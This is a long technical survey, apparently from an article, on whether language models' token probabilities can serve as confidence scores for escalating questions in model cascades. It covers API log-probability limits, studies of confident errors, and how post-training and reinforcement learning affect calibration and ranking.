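The service's confidence value isn't the probability of an answer the model has already written, so to check such an answer, a developer would have to send it back in a second request and ask the model something like "Is this answer correct?" The document-storage company Box uses the service to sort business documents and sends the less confident cases to human reviewers. In Box's own test on 30 insurance certificates, the service chose the next step about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary API, with the same accuracy. The test was too small to show how well the confidence values identify mistakes.

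### What an open-weight model gives instead

A program that runs an open-weight model can read the raw score of every token in the vocabulary at every step, so it can compute all the scores in the last section exactly. It can also run the model over existing text, including text the model didn't write, and read the probability of each token. Kim and Kang needed this to keep the answers fixed while changing the text before them, and the shirt-number system needed it to rescore its finished output without the format restriction.

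Storing the full distribution is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, a 500-token answer would take up 300 megabytes. It is easier to compute the entropy or self-certainty as the model writes and keep one number per token.

The probabilities also depend on when the program records them. When sampling, programs often divide the raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely still. For example, if only two tokens are possible, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.84 and 0.16. Many programs also drop the least likely tokens and rescale the rest. Probabilities recorded after these steps depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, so scores from runs with different settings aren't comparable.

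These advantages belong to whoever runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others may return only a short list of probabilities, as OpenAI does.

### What a short list leaves out

OpenAI's API returns the log-probability of each token in the answer and, on request, of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The API may return fewer than the developer asked for, according to its reference. Whether this is enough depends on which score the developer uses.

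| Score | Written token only | Short list | Model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, mean, minimum, quantiles | exact | exact | exact |
| Margin between the top two tokens | no | exact | exact |
| Renormalised multiple-choice score | no | exact if every letter is listed, otherwise a range | exact |
| Entropy | no | a range | exact |
| Self-certainty | no | a lower limit | exact |
| Probability of text the model didn't write | no | no | exact |

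The most common scores, including the mean log-probability, therefore lose no information, but entropy does. Suppose the API lists five tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. These add up to 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 belongs to unlisted tokens. The five listed tokens contribute 0.67 nats to the entropy.

The unlisted tokens' contribution to the entropy depends on how the remaining 0.04 of probability is divided among them. None can have a probability above 0.02, or it would have been listed. They add the least, 0.16, if two tokens have 0.02 each, and the most, 0.61, if the 0.04 is spread evenly over the rest of a 150,000-token vocabulary. The true entropy is therefore between 0.82 and 1.27.

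Rescaling the listed probabilities, as Bouchard and colleagues did, gives an entropy of 0.65 here, which is below the lowest value the true entropy could have. The error may not matter much if it is similar for every answer, because the answers' ranking would stay the same.

Self-certainty is harder to recover from a short list of token probabilities. Every unlisted token counts towards the score and could have a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the list sets no upper limit on the score.

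### Missing and misleading fields

A model that supports log-probabilities may still fail to return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models with reasoning switched off. An API user requests log-probabilities with one setting and chooses how many alternative tokens to list at each position with another.

| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
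|---|---|---|
| Include log-probabilities | works | works |
| Set the number of alternatives only | reply has no log-probabilities | reply has no log-probabilities |
| Both, with one alternative | works | works |
| Both, with two or more alternatives | works, tested up to five | server error |

With the newer models, users could therefore get the mean log-probability but not the margin or an approximate entropy. The errors were also inconsistent. In a later post, a user reported that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternative tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini still returned an error. The user who started the thread had seen errors on GPT-5.2 even without requesting alternatives, but another user couldn't reproduce them.

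A second fault affects structured output, where the API forces the answer into a fixed format. A developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, wanted a confidence score for classification labels. GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for nine tokens without structured output and for none with it. GPT-5.2 also returned none with structured output, while GPT-4.1 returned them as expected. The fault is inconvenient because short fields in a fixed format are among the easiest answers to score. A developer could describe the format in the prompt and check the result afterwards, though the answer may occasionally be malformed.

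These reports concern models up to GPT-5.4, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since. An empty log-probability field is more dangerous than an error message because the request appears to have succeeded. In many programming languages the sum of an empty list is 0, and a log-probability of 0 means certainty. A program that adds up the log-probabilities without checking for an empty list would give every such answer the highest possible score, so a cascade would never escalate them. The simplest safeguard is to check that every token of the answer has a log-probability, and to escalate the question if any are missing.

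A placeholder value could cause the opposite problem by making a good answer look very doubtful. The forum user who guessed at OpenAI's motives also claimed that the company's API had replaced the probability of any written token outside the 20 most likely with a placeholder. If the placeholder is a large negative number, a single such token could pull the mean down sharply.

### Only the cheap model has to show its probabilities

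These restrictions matter less in a two-model cascade because the system uses the stronger model's answer without scoring it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro or a Claude model can therefore be the second model even if it returns only text. In a three-model cascade, the first two models need to expose their token probabilities, unless the system has another way to judge the second model's answers.

The first model could be an open-weight model or GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much per token as GPT-6 Sol. Using Luna this way requires switching off its reasoning, which probably worsens its answers to harder questions and so increases the number of questions that need escalating. The developer can still ask Luna to explain its steps in the answer, where the API returns a log-probability for each token.

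An application that uses only a closed model has fewer options. It could score the closed model's answer using the token probabilities an open-weight model assigns to it. But these measure how likely the open model would have been to write that answer, which may be a poor guide to the closed model's uncertainty. This method also requires a second model, which token probabilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

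Providers can also withdraw access. Gemini 3 users lost their log-probabilities overnight, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Any escalation threshold chosen for GPT-5.1 will have to be chosen again for its replacement. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the files, which is a good practical reason to put one first in the cascade.

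## When is a more probable answer more likely to be correct?

Token probabilities help a cascade only if answers with higher probability are right more often. Zenn and Geiping (2026) found in *When are likely answers right?* that this depends on which answers are compared. They tested 14 open models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Half were base models, which have only been pretrained, and half had also been post-trained, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model answered six benchmarks of 445 to 500 questions each, using eight decoding methods, which are procedures for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Zenn and Geiping recorded whether each response was correct and the log-probability of the whole response, including any written reasoning, then made four comparisons.

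| What is compared | What stays fixed | Is the more probable output more often correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different questions | model, benchmark, decoding method | usually |
| Several answers to one question | model, question, decoding method | not on average, except in maths |
| Different settings of one decoding method | model, benchmark | not consistently |
| Different decoding methods | model, benchmark | not consistently |

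A cascade relies on the comparison between different questions, and best-of-N on the comparison between answers to one question.

### Answers to different questions

For each benchmark, Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses by log-probability, divided them into ten groups of equal size, and measured the correlation between the groups' average log-probability and their accuracy. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was almost perfect on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. It was weaker but still positive on HumanEval (short Python programs) and on three multiple-choice tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and MMLU (here algebra, anatomy and astronomy). Across all the models, the strength of the correlation depended on the benchmark and on whether the model had been post-trained, but hardly at all on the decoding method.

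The exception was IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. The correlation between probability and correctness was negative for base models, often strongly, and small but positive for post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few examples of instruction-following. A base model's most probable continuation is ordinary prose, which contains commas.

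A correlation between ten group averages can be much stronger than the link between individual scores and correct answers. Suppose the groups' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced, and accuracy rises evenly from 55% in the lowest group to 64% in the highest. The ten points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1, but the AUROC is only about 0.53. The MATH500 result therefore shows that accuracy rises steadily with log-probability, but it doesn't show that the score separates right answers from wrong ones well. Zenn and Geiping also computed a rank correlation over individual responses and found the same pattern with less extreme values.

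The link between probability and correctness was stronger where the model was more often right. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and decoding method, accuracy correlated with the strength of the link at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. This is a problem for a cascade, since the score tends to work worst where the cheap model makes the most mistakes. But the results cluster by benchmark, so some of the trend may come from the kind of task rather than accuracy itself.

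### Several answers to the same question

Zenn and Geiping also drew 32 responses to each question at a low temperature and measured the rank correlation between probability and correctness within each question. The correlations centred on zero and were negative on about as many questions as they were positive. MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. The correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right, though it varied widely.

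A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can help compare answers to different questions, but not answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld et al., 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a model gets "easy" questions right 95% of the time and "hard" ones 5% of the time, and every answer scores 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly. If half the questions are easy, the AUROC is 0.95, and a cascade that escalates the hard half will be right on 95% of the answers it keeps. But all answers to the same question have the same score, so the score can't rank them.

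Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 30 responses per question from nine post-trained models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, and compared each correct response with each wrong one to the same question. The length-normalised probability was higher for the correct response in 59.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a little more encouraging than Zenn and Geiping's result, perhaps because two of the four datasets were maths problems. Better calibration didn't mean better discrimination between correct and wrong responses in these pairs. When the models rated their own answers as 0 or 1, the rating had a much lower calibration error than the response probability (0.005 against 0.090, after rescaling both), but favoured the correct response in only 52.2% of pairs.

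Making a model write more probable text does not reliably make its answers more accurate. Zenn and Geiping found that changing a decoding method's settings nearly always changed the log-probability, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction about as often as in the same one. No method reliably beat plain sampling at a low temperature. Earlier research found that beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, often produces repetitive text, and that its output gets worse as it keeps more partial answers.

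### Right answers with low probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how different wordings of one idea compete for probability, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. One of its examples is "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model is asked what programmers type their code on, and gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.30 and "typewriter" 0.35. The right idea has a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable single answer is wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the paper proposes adjusting each option's probability for how likely that wording is in the task generally.

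Splitting probability among synonyms can't explain every mistake. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows this for questions with a list of options. In its example, the right option is "whirlpool bath" but the model picks "puddle". Suppose "puddle" has probability 0.50, "whirlpool bath" 0.20, the other options together 0.10, and everything off the list 0.20. Even if all the probability off the list belonged to synonyms such as "hot tub", the right idea would have only 0.40, so splitting can't explain the mistake. In general, splitting can't change the choice if the probability off the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. It can still lower the score of a right answer and cause a needless escalation.

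Questions with several right answers, like the one that asked GPT-3 for a prime number, also split the probability. A model that can name both main factions in the English Civil War might give each a probability of 0.5 when asked for one of them. A right answer would get the same score if the model split the probability equally between it and a wrong answer.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that token probabilities were better at ranking answers by correctness when a question had one right answer than when it had several. It tested four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. The prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.580 with one right answer to 0.417 with several when the score was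 the probability of the whole answer. For perplexity, it fell from 0.556 to 0.372. The other 14 methods, which included sampling the model again and asking it for its confidence, also did worse on average when several answers were right, so the weakness isn't limited to token probabilities.

A correct answer can also get a low score because there are several ways to word it. When asked why the sky is blue, a model might give "Sunlight", "The" and "Because" a probability of about 0.3 each as the first word, even if all three lead to the same explanation.

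Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a score designed to ignore doubt about wording. At each position, it separates the likely alternatives that agree with the text from those that contradict it, so a choice between "began" and "started" shouldn't lower the score. The score was still badly calibrated on long scientific answers, probably in part because it multiplies the confidence of every token, and the responses averaged between 286 and 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. The study focused on calibration, so the score may rank answers better than this result suggests.

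### Wrong answers with high probability

Some needless escalations are acceptable in a cascade, but a wrong answer with a high score goes straight to the user. Many such answers come from mistakes that the model has learned well. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that asserts "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as fluently as it would state a fact.

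The usual test for such mistakes is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, mostly about common misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers to these questions appear often in training data. Cho and colleagues studied 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They compared confidence measures based on a model's output with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled answers to read the model's internal activations. The main output-based measures were semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The probes did far better on TruthfulQA, but the two approaches did equally well on ordinary questions. Raw token probabilities should have the same weakness as the other output-based measures, because a model gives high probability to a falsehood it has learned well.

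Sydney is also more famous than Canberra, which may make it a more likely word in any answer about Australia. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models named the wrong person, place or thing, it was more popular than the right one in about 40% to 70% of cases. If two names are picked at random, the first will be the more popular one half the time, so this is limited evidence that models favour popular names. In 20% to 40% of cases, the wrong name also appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right one did.

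Other mistakes are arbitrary, and these are easier to catch. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The model splits the probability between the two answers, so neither can score very high.

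Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this difference matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of short factual questions, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but 0.46 to 0.63, often no better than guessing, when they were self-consistent.

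Larger models still make these errors. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If this trend continues, token probabilities will fail to reveal a growing share of a better model's mistakes. However, different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

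*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model and Sonnet sometimes repeated their mistakes when sampled again. Three further samples all gave the original wrong answer in four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Sonnet errors, including one about where the ambulance originated. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

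A model can make a confident error even on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had scores above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors also overlapped between settings far more than chance would predict (27% against 4% for Llama on trivia questions, using the probability of the first token), so they weren't just noise.

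An argument from the user can have a similar effect. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of about 0.85 before the user tried to persuade the model to change its answer. Afterward, the AUROC dropped to 0.630 and accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44. A score that works on single questions may therefore need retesting before it is used in a chatbot.

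Vague questions are another source of false confidence. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many levels a game has, where the answer is 256 in total but 21 if only the levels before the difficulty stops rising are counted. A model might divide its probability between the two answers, or it might give one with high confidence. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the models nearly always answered according to one interpretation and almost never responded with a clarifying question. Gemma 3 12B had higher confidence on vague questions than on clear questions it got wrong. The prediction-rejection ratio for the probability of the whole answer fell from 0.580 on clear questions alone to 0.438 when vague questions were mixed in. The test counted any direct answer to a vague question as wrong, which is a stricter standard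 than many users would apply.

### How often models are confidently wrong

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets. They treated an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Their counts for five post-trained models also show how accurate the confident answers were.

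| Post-trained model | Accuracy, all answers | Confident answers | Accuracy, confident answers | Confident errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 5,499 | 75% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.9% | 6,908 | 74% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% | 5,592 | 89% | 2.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47.6% | 5,326 | 89% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 43.4% | 8,788 | 77% | 9.3% |

Confident answers were right about twice as often as answers in general, so the score is clearly informative. But the highest accuracy for confident answers was 89%, which is still below 95%. A cascade that kept only Qwen3 8B's confident answers would escalate more than two thirds of the questions, and a quarter of the answers it kept would still be wrong. Post-training seems to cause much of the problem, because the base versions of these models were confidently wrong on only 0.2% to 0.5% of questions.

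These confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, about which a model has probably seen little text. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each of these questions from the post-trained models, the same wrong name came back for 68.4% of the confident errors. The questions were chosen to cover many obscure subjects, so confident errors may be rarer in everyday use.

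### Facts, multiple choice, code and open-ended writing

Short factual answers are a fairly good case for token probabilities, because they leave little room for different wordings and the main danger is a well-learned mistake. In multiple choice, where a single letter leaves no room at all, the letter's probability is more trustworthy when the question calls for memory than when it calls for calculation. Müller and colleagues compared base, post-trained and reasoning models from five providers, and found much higher calibration errors on GPQA and on a multiple-choice version of grade-school maths problems than on MMLU. A plausible explanation is that a model which answers a maths problem with one letter has no chance to work through the steps, so the letter's probability can't reflect doubts about them. (What happens when a model does write out its steps is the subject of a later section.)

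The choice of model can matter as much as the task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found calibration errors ranging from 0.085 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.497 for Gemma 3 4B. Both models did poorly on the test, with Llama answering 23% of the questions correctly and Gemma 16%. Llama's low error doesn't mean its scores were useful, because giving every answer a score of 0.23 would have produced an even lower error. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend checking the spread of the scores as well as the average error.

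Code combines several of these difficulties. Two correct programs can differ in variable names, loops and overall approach, so probability is split among far more alternatives than "computer" and "PC". Averaging also hides the single wrong symbol that can break a program, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Python experiment. This fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that the link between probability and correctness is weaker on HumanEval than on MATH500. It is less obvious why probability works so well for maths, since maths solutions can vary in wording too. Perhaps each step in a calculation leaves little freedom, so an unlikely token is more often a mistake than a choice of style.

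There is much less evidence for open-ended writing, partly because a poem or an essay has no correct answer. Researchers can only test particular qualities, such as whether the text follows instructions. On IFEval, the closest of the six benchmarks to open-ended writing, the link between probability and correctness was small for post-trained models and negative for base models. For an instruction such as a 200-word limit, counting the words is a better test than token probability.

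## What does post-training do to the signal?

Huang and colleagues found many more confident errors in post-trained models than in their base versions. Much of the difference arises because pretraining and post-training reward different things.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning then scores answers the model writes itself and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem.

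### Why pretraining and reinforcement learning pull in different directions

In pretraining, the model's loss at each position is minus the log-probability it assigned to the actual next token. Suppose that, given the information available to the model, the next token will be A 70% of the time and B 30%. The table shows the model's average loss for different probabilities it could assign to A, alongside its average reward if it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

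| Probability given to A | Average pretraining loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.70, its true frequency. The reward keeps rising as the probability of B falls, so it is highest when the model always writes A. Wagner and Abend's biased coin example describes the same situation.

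Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. For whole answers, making the adjustment requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

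The argument depends on the pretraining loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, not from token probabilities. The version with direct preference optimisation was much worse calibrated than the other two.

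Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU whatever dataset they had been tuned on. The loss encourages calibration on the tuning examples, which may be quite different from the questions the model is later asked.

Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the responses that earn higher rewards. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update then makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

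Unless something in the training rewards variety, a model has no reason to keep alternative correct responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in arguing that the best strategy is then always to put all the probability on a single correct response, since a model that divides its probability among several correct responses also earns the full reward. The reward also does not penalise a model for being as sure of a guess as of a fact. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that many scoring systems give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under these systems, guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

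### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave probabilities that closely matched how often they were right, even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included worked examples. It also depended heavily on the question format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

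Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on a version of their model trained with RLHF. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 without changing which answer ranks higher. The training had apparently spread the scores further apart without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

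OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became the standard citation for the same pattern in a leading commercial model. Post-training made the model's calibration worse even where accuracy improved. But the size of the problem varied a lot between OpenAI's models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

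*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened both the calibration error of Llama-70B's log-probabilities and the accuracy of the answers that remain as a system discards more of the least confident ones. The second measure depends on how good the model is as well as on how well the log-probabilities rank its answers. Tian and colleagues gave the explanation above, that RLHF moves probability onto the preferred answers instead of matching it to how often each answer is right. They mainly proposed asking the model to state its confidence in words.

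### Six models before and after post-training

Post-trained models are usually prompted with a chat template, markers that divide the text into the user's messages and the assistant's replies. A more recent paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), separates the effect of the template from that of post-training. It tests six models on MMLU questions in three conditions: the base version with a plain prompt, the post-trained version with the same prompt, and the post-trained version with its chat template. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer letters' probabilities.

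| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
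| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Post-training itself added 0.131 to the error on average, and the template only another 0.027. The larger model in each family suffered less, though three pairs are too few to establish a rule. The differences between families are also striking. The error for Gemma 3 4B rose nearly sevenfold, while for Llama 3.1 70B it didn't quite double. (These errors count the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so they aren't comparable with most others in the literature.)

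### Chat models' probabilities still predict correctness

A cascade depends more on whether post-trained scores still rank right answers above wrong ones, which none of this shows. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested the ranking on 14 chat models, including two from OpenAI. They used five multiple-choice datasets and two versions of the prompt, about 600,000 prompts in total, and took the probability of the answer letter as the score.

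Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated (a correlation of −0.21, which could easily be chance). But AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities rank correct answers above wrong ones, rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), from 0.518 for the weakest model to 0.855 for the strongest.

Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. In the stricter of two scoring systems, a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. Under Chow's rule, a model with calibrated probabilities should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds, so setting the threshold takes no labelled data. That threshold doesn't suit overconfident models, so the researchers chose one for each model using 20 labelled questions, which worked almost as well as using half the dataset. The table shows some of the results, with scores in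 points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | −78.5 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
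| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The large gains at the top of the table mean little, because Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B still scored below 0 when they used their probabilities to decide when to abstain, and a model that never answered would score 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral make a better comparison because they were about equally accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities were much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it gained 25 points from abstaining, while Mixtral gained 9. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained just 0.3 points.

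Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty information without erasing it. Their AUROC values show that a good deal of information remains, but the study didn't test the base versions, so it can't show how much ranking ability post-training removed. The results also varied by task. On WinoGrande, which asks who or what a deliberately tricky pronoun refers to, the average AUROC was only 0.579, although GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.777.

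### What reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds

The chat models in that study came before RLVR was widespread. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. The model had already been post-trained, and they switched off its long reasoning mode. During training they tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, sampling eight responses to each problem.

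Average confidence rose steadily during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Any escalation threshold chosen before the training would be useless afterwards. With the final average and variance, at most 14% of responses can have a confidence below 0.9, which is slightly above the initial average. The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but a product of 0.88 over a 500-token solution would require an average token probability of 0.9997, so the figures are presumably geometric means.

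Reinforcement learning improved calibration by one measure and worsened it by another. Over five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.263 because the higher accuracy closed some of the gap with confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a measure restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their formula can't give a value larger than the ECE, so they must have computed the measure in some other way, perhaps by averaging only over the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the two results are compatible, because fewer answers were overconfident after training but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger for those answers.

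### Can scores near 1 still rank the answers?

Squeezing every score towards 1 does not by itself harm the ranking, as the squeezed column in the first section showed. It matters whether the scores of right and wrong answers keep their order as they rise.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the mean log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses before and after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Both means rose, and the gap between them narrowed. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of the ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

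Post-training may weaken the signal, but a narrower gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers isn't enough to show it, because the spread of the scores matters too. Suppose right answers average −0.10 and wrong ones −0.20, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The AUROC is then 0.92. If training shrinks the gap to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.01, the AUROC is still 0.92. If the gap shrinks to 0.02 but the standard deviation only halves, to 0.025, the AUROC drops to 0.71.

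Ma and colleagues report AUROC directly for Qwen3-8B, and their results suggest a small loss after post-training. The average over the five maths benchmarks fell from 0.776 to 0.749. AUROC fell on four of them, most on the 2024 AMC (0.759 to 0.693), and rose slightly on the 2023 AMC. It also rose by 0.02 to 0.13 on three coding benchmarks, but it is unclear from the reported figures whether those scores came from token probabilities or from the model's stated confidence. Competition sets are also small, so differences of a few hundredths could be noise. In this 8-billion-parameter model, after a fairly short training run, the signal mostly kept its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Longer training might weaken it more, as Kadavath and colleagues feared.

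Even if post-training preserves the order of the scores, rounding can lose some of it. When most scores lie between 0.97 and 1, the scores of right and wrong answers differ in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding to two places creates many ties. Keeping the log-probabilities unrounded avoids this.

A model also doesn't seem to need to become overconfident to give better answers. Jin and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that rewards entropy, which spreads probability over more tokens. The larger the term, the less overconfident the model became, while a term that penalised entropy made it more overconfident. When they adjusted the term during training to hold entropy near its starting level, the model was more accurate on the 2024 AIME than with ordinary GRPO.

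### Training a model to be calibrated

Other fixes change what the model learns during training. The simplest is label smoothing, which is used in supervised fine-tuning. It sets the target for the correct token slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other tokens, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* reports lower calibration error on MMLU for every model tested, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

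For reinforcement learning, the best-known method asks the model to state a confidence after its answer and scores both. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe one version, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence,

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 when it outputs a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.40 when it outputs 1, so the reward favors accurate confidence. In general, a model that outputs its true chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so the reward also favors being right more often.

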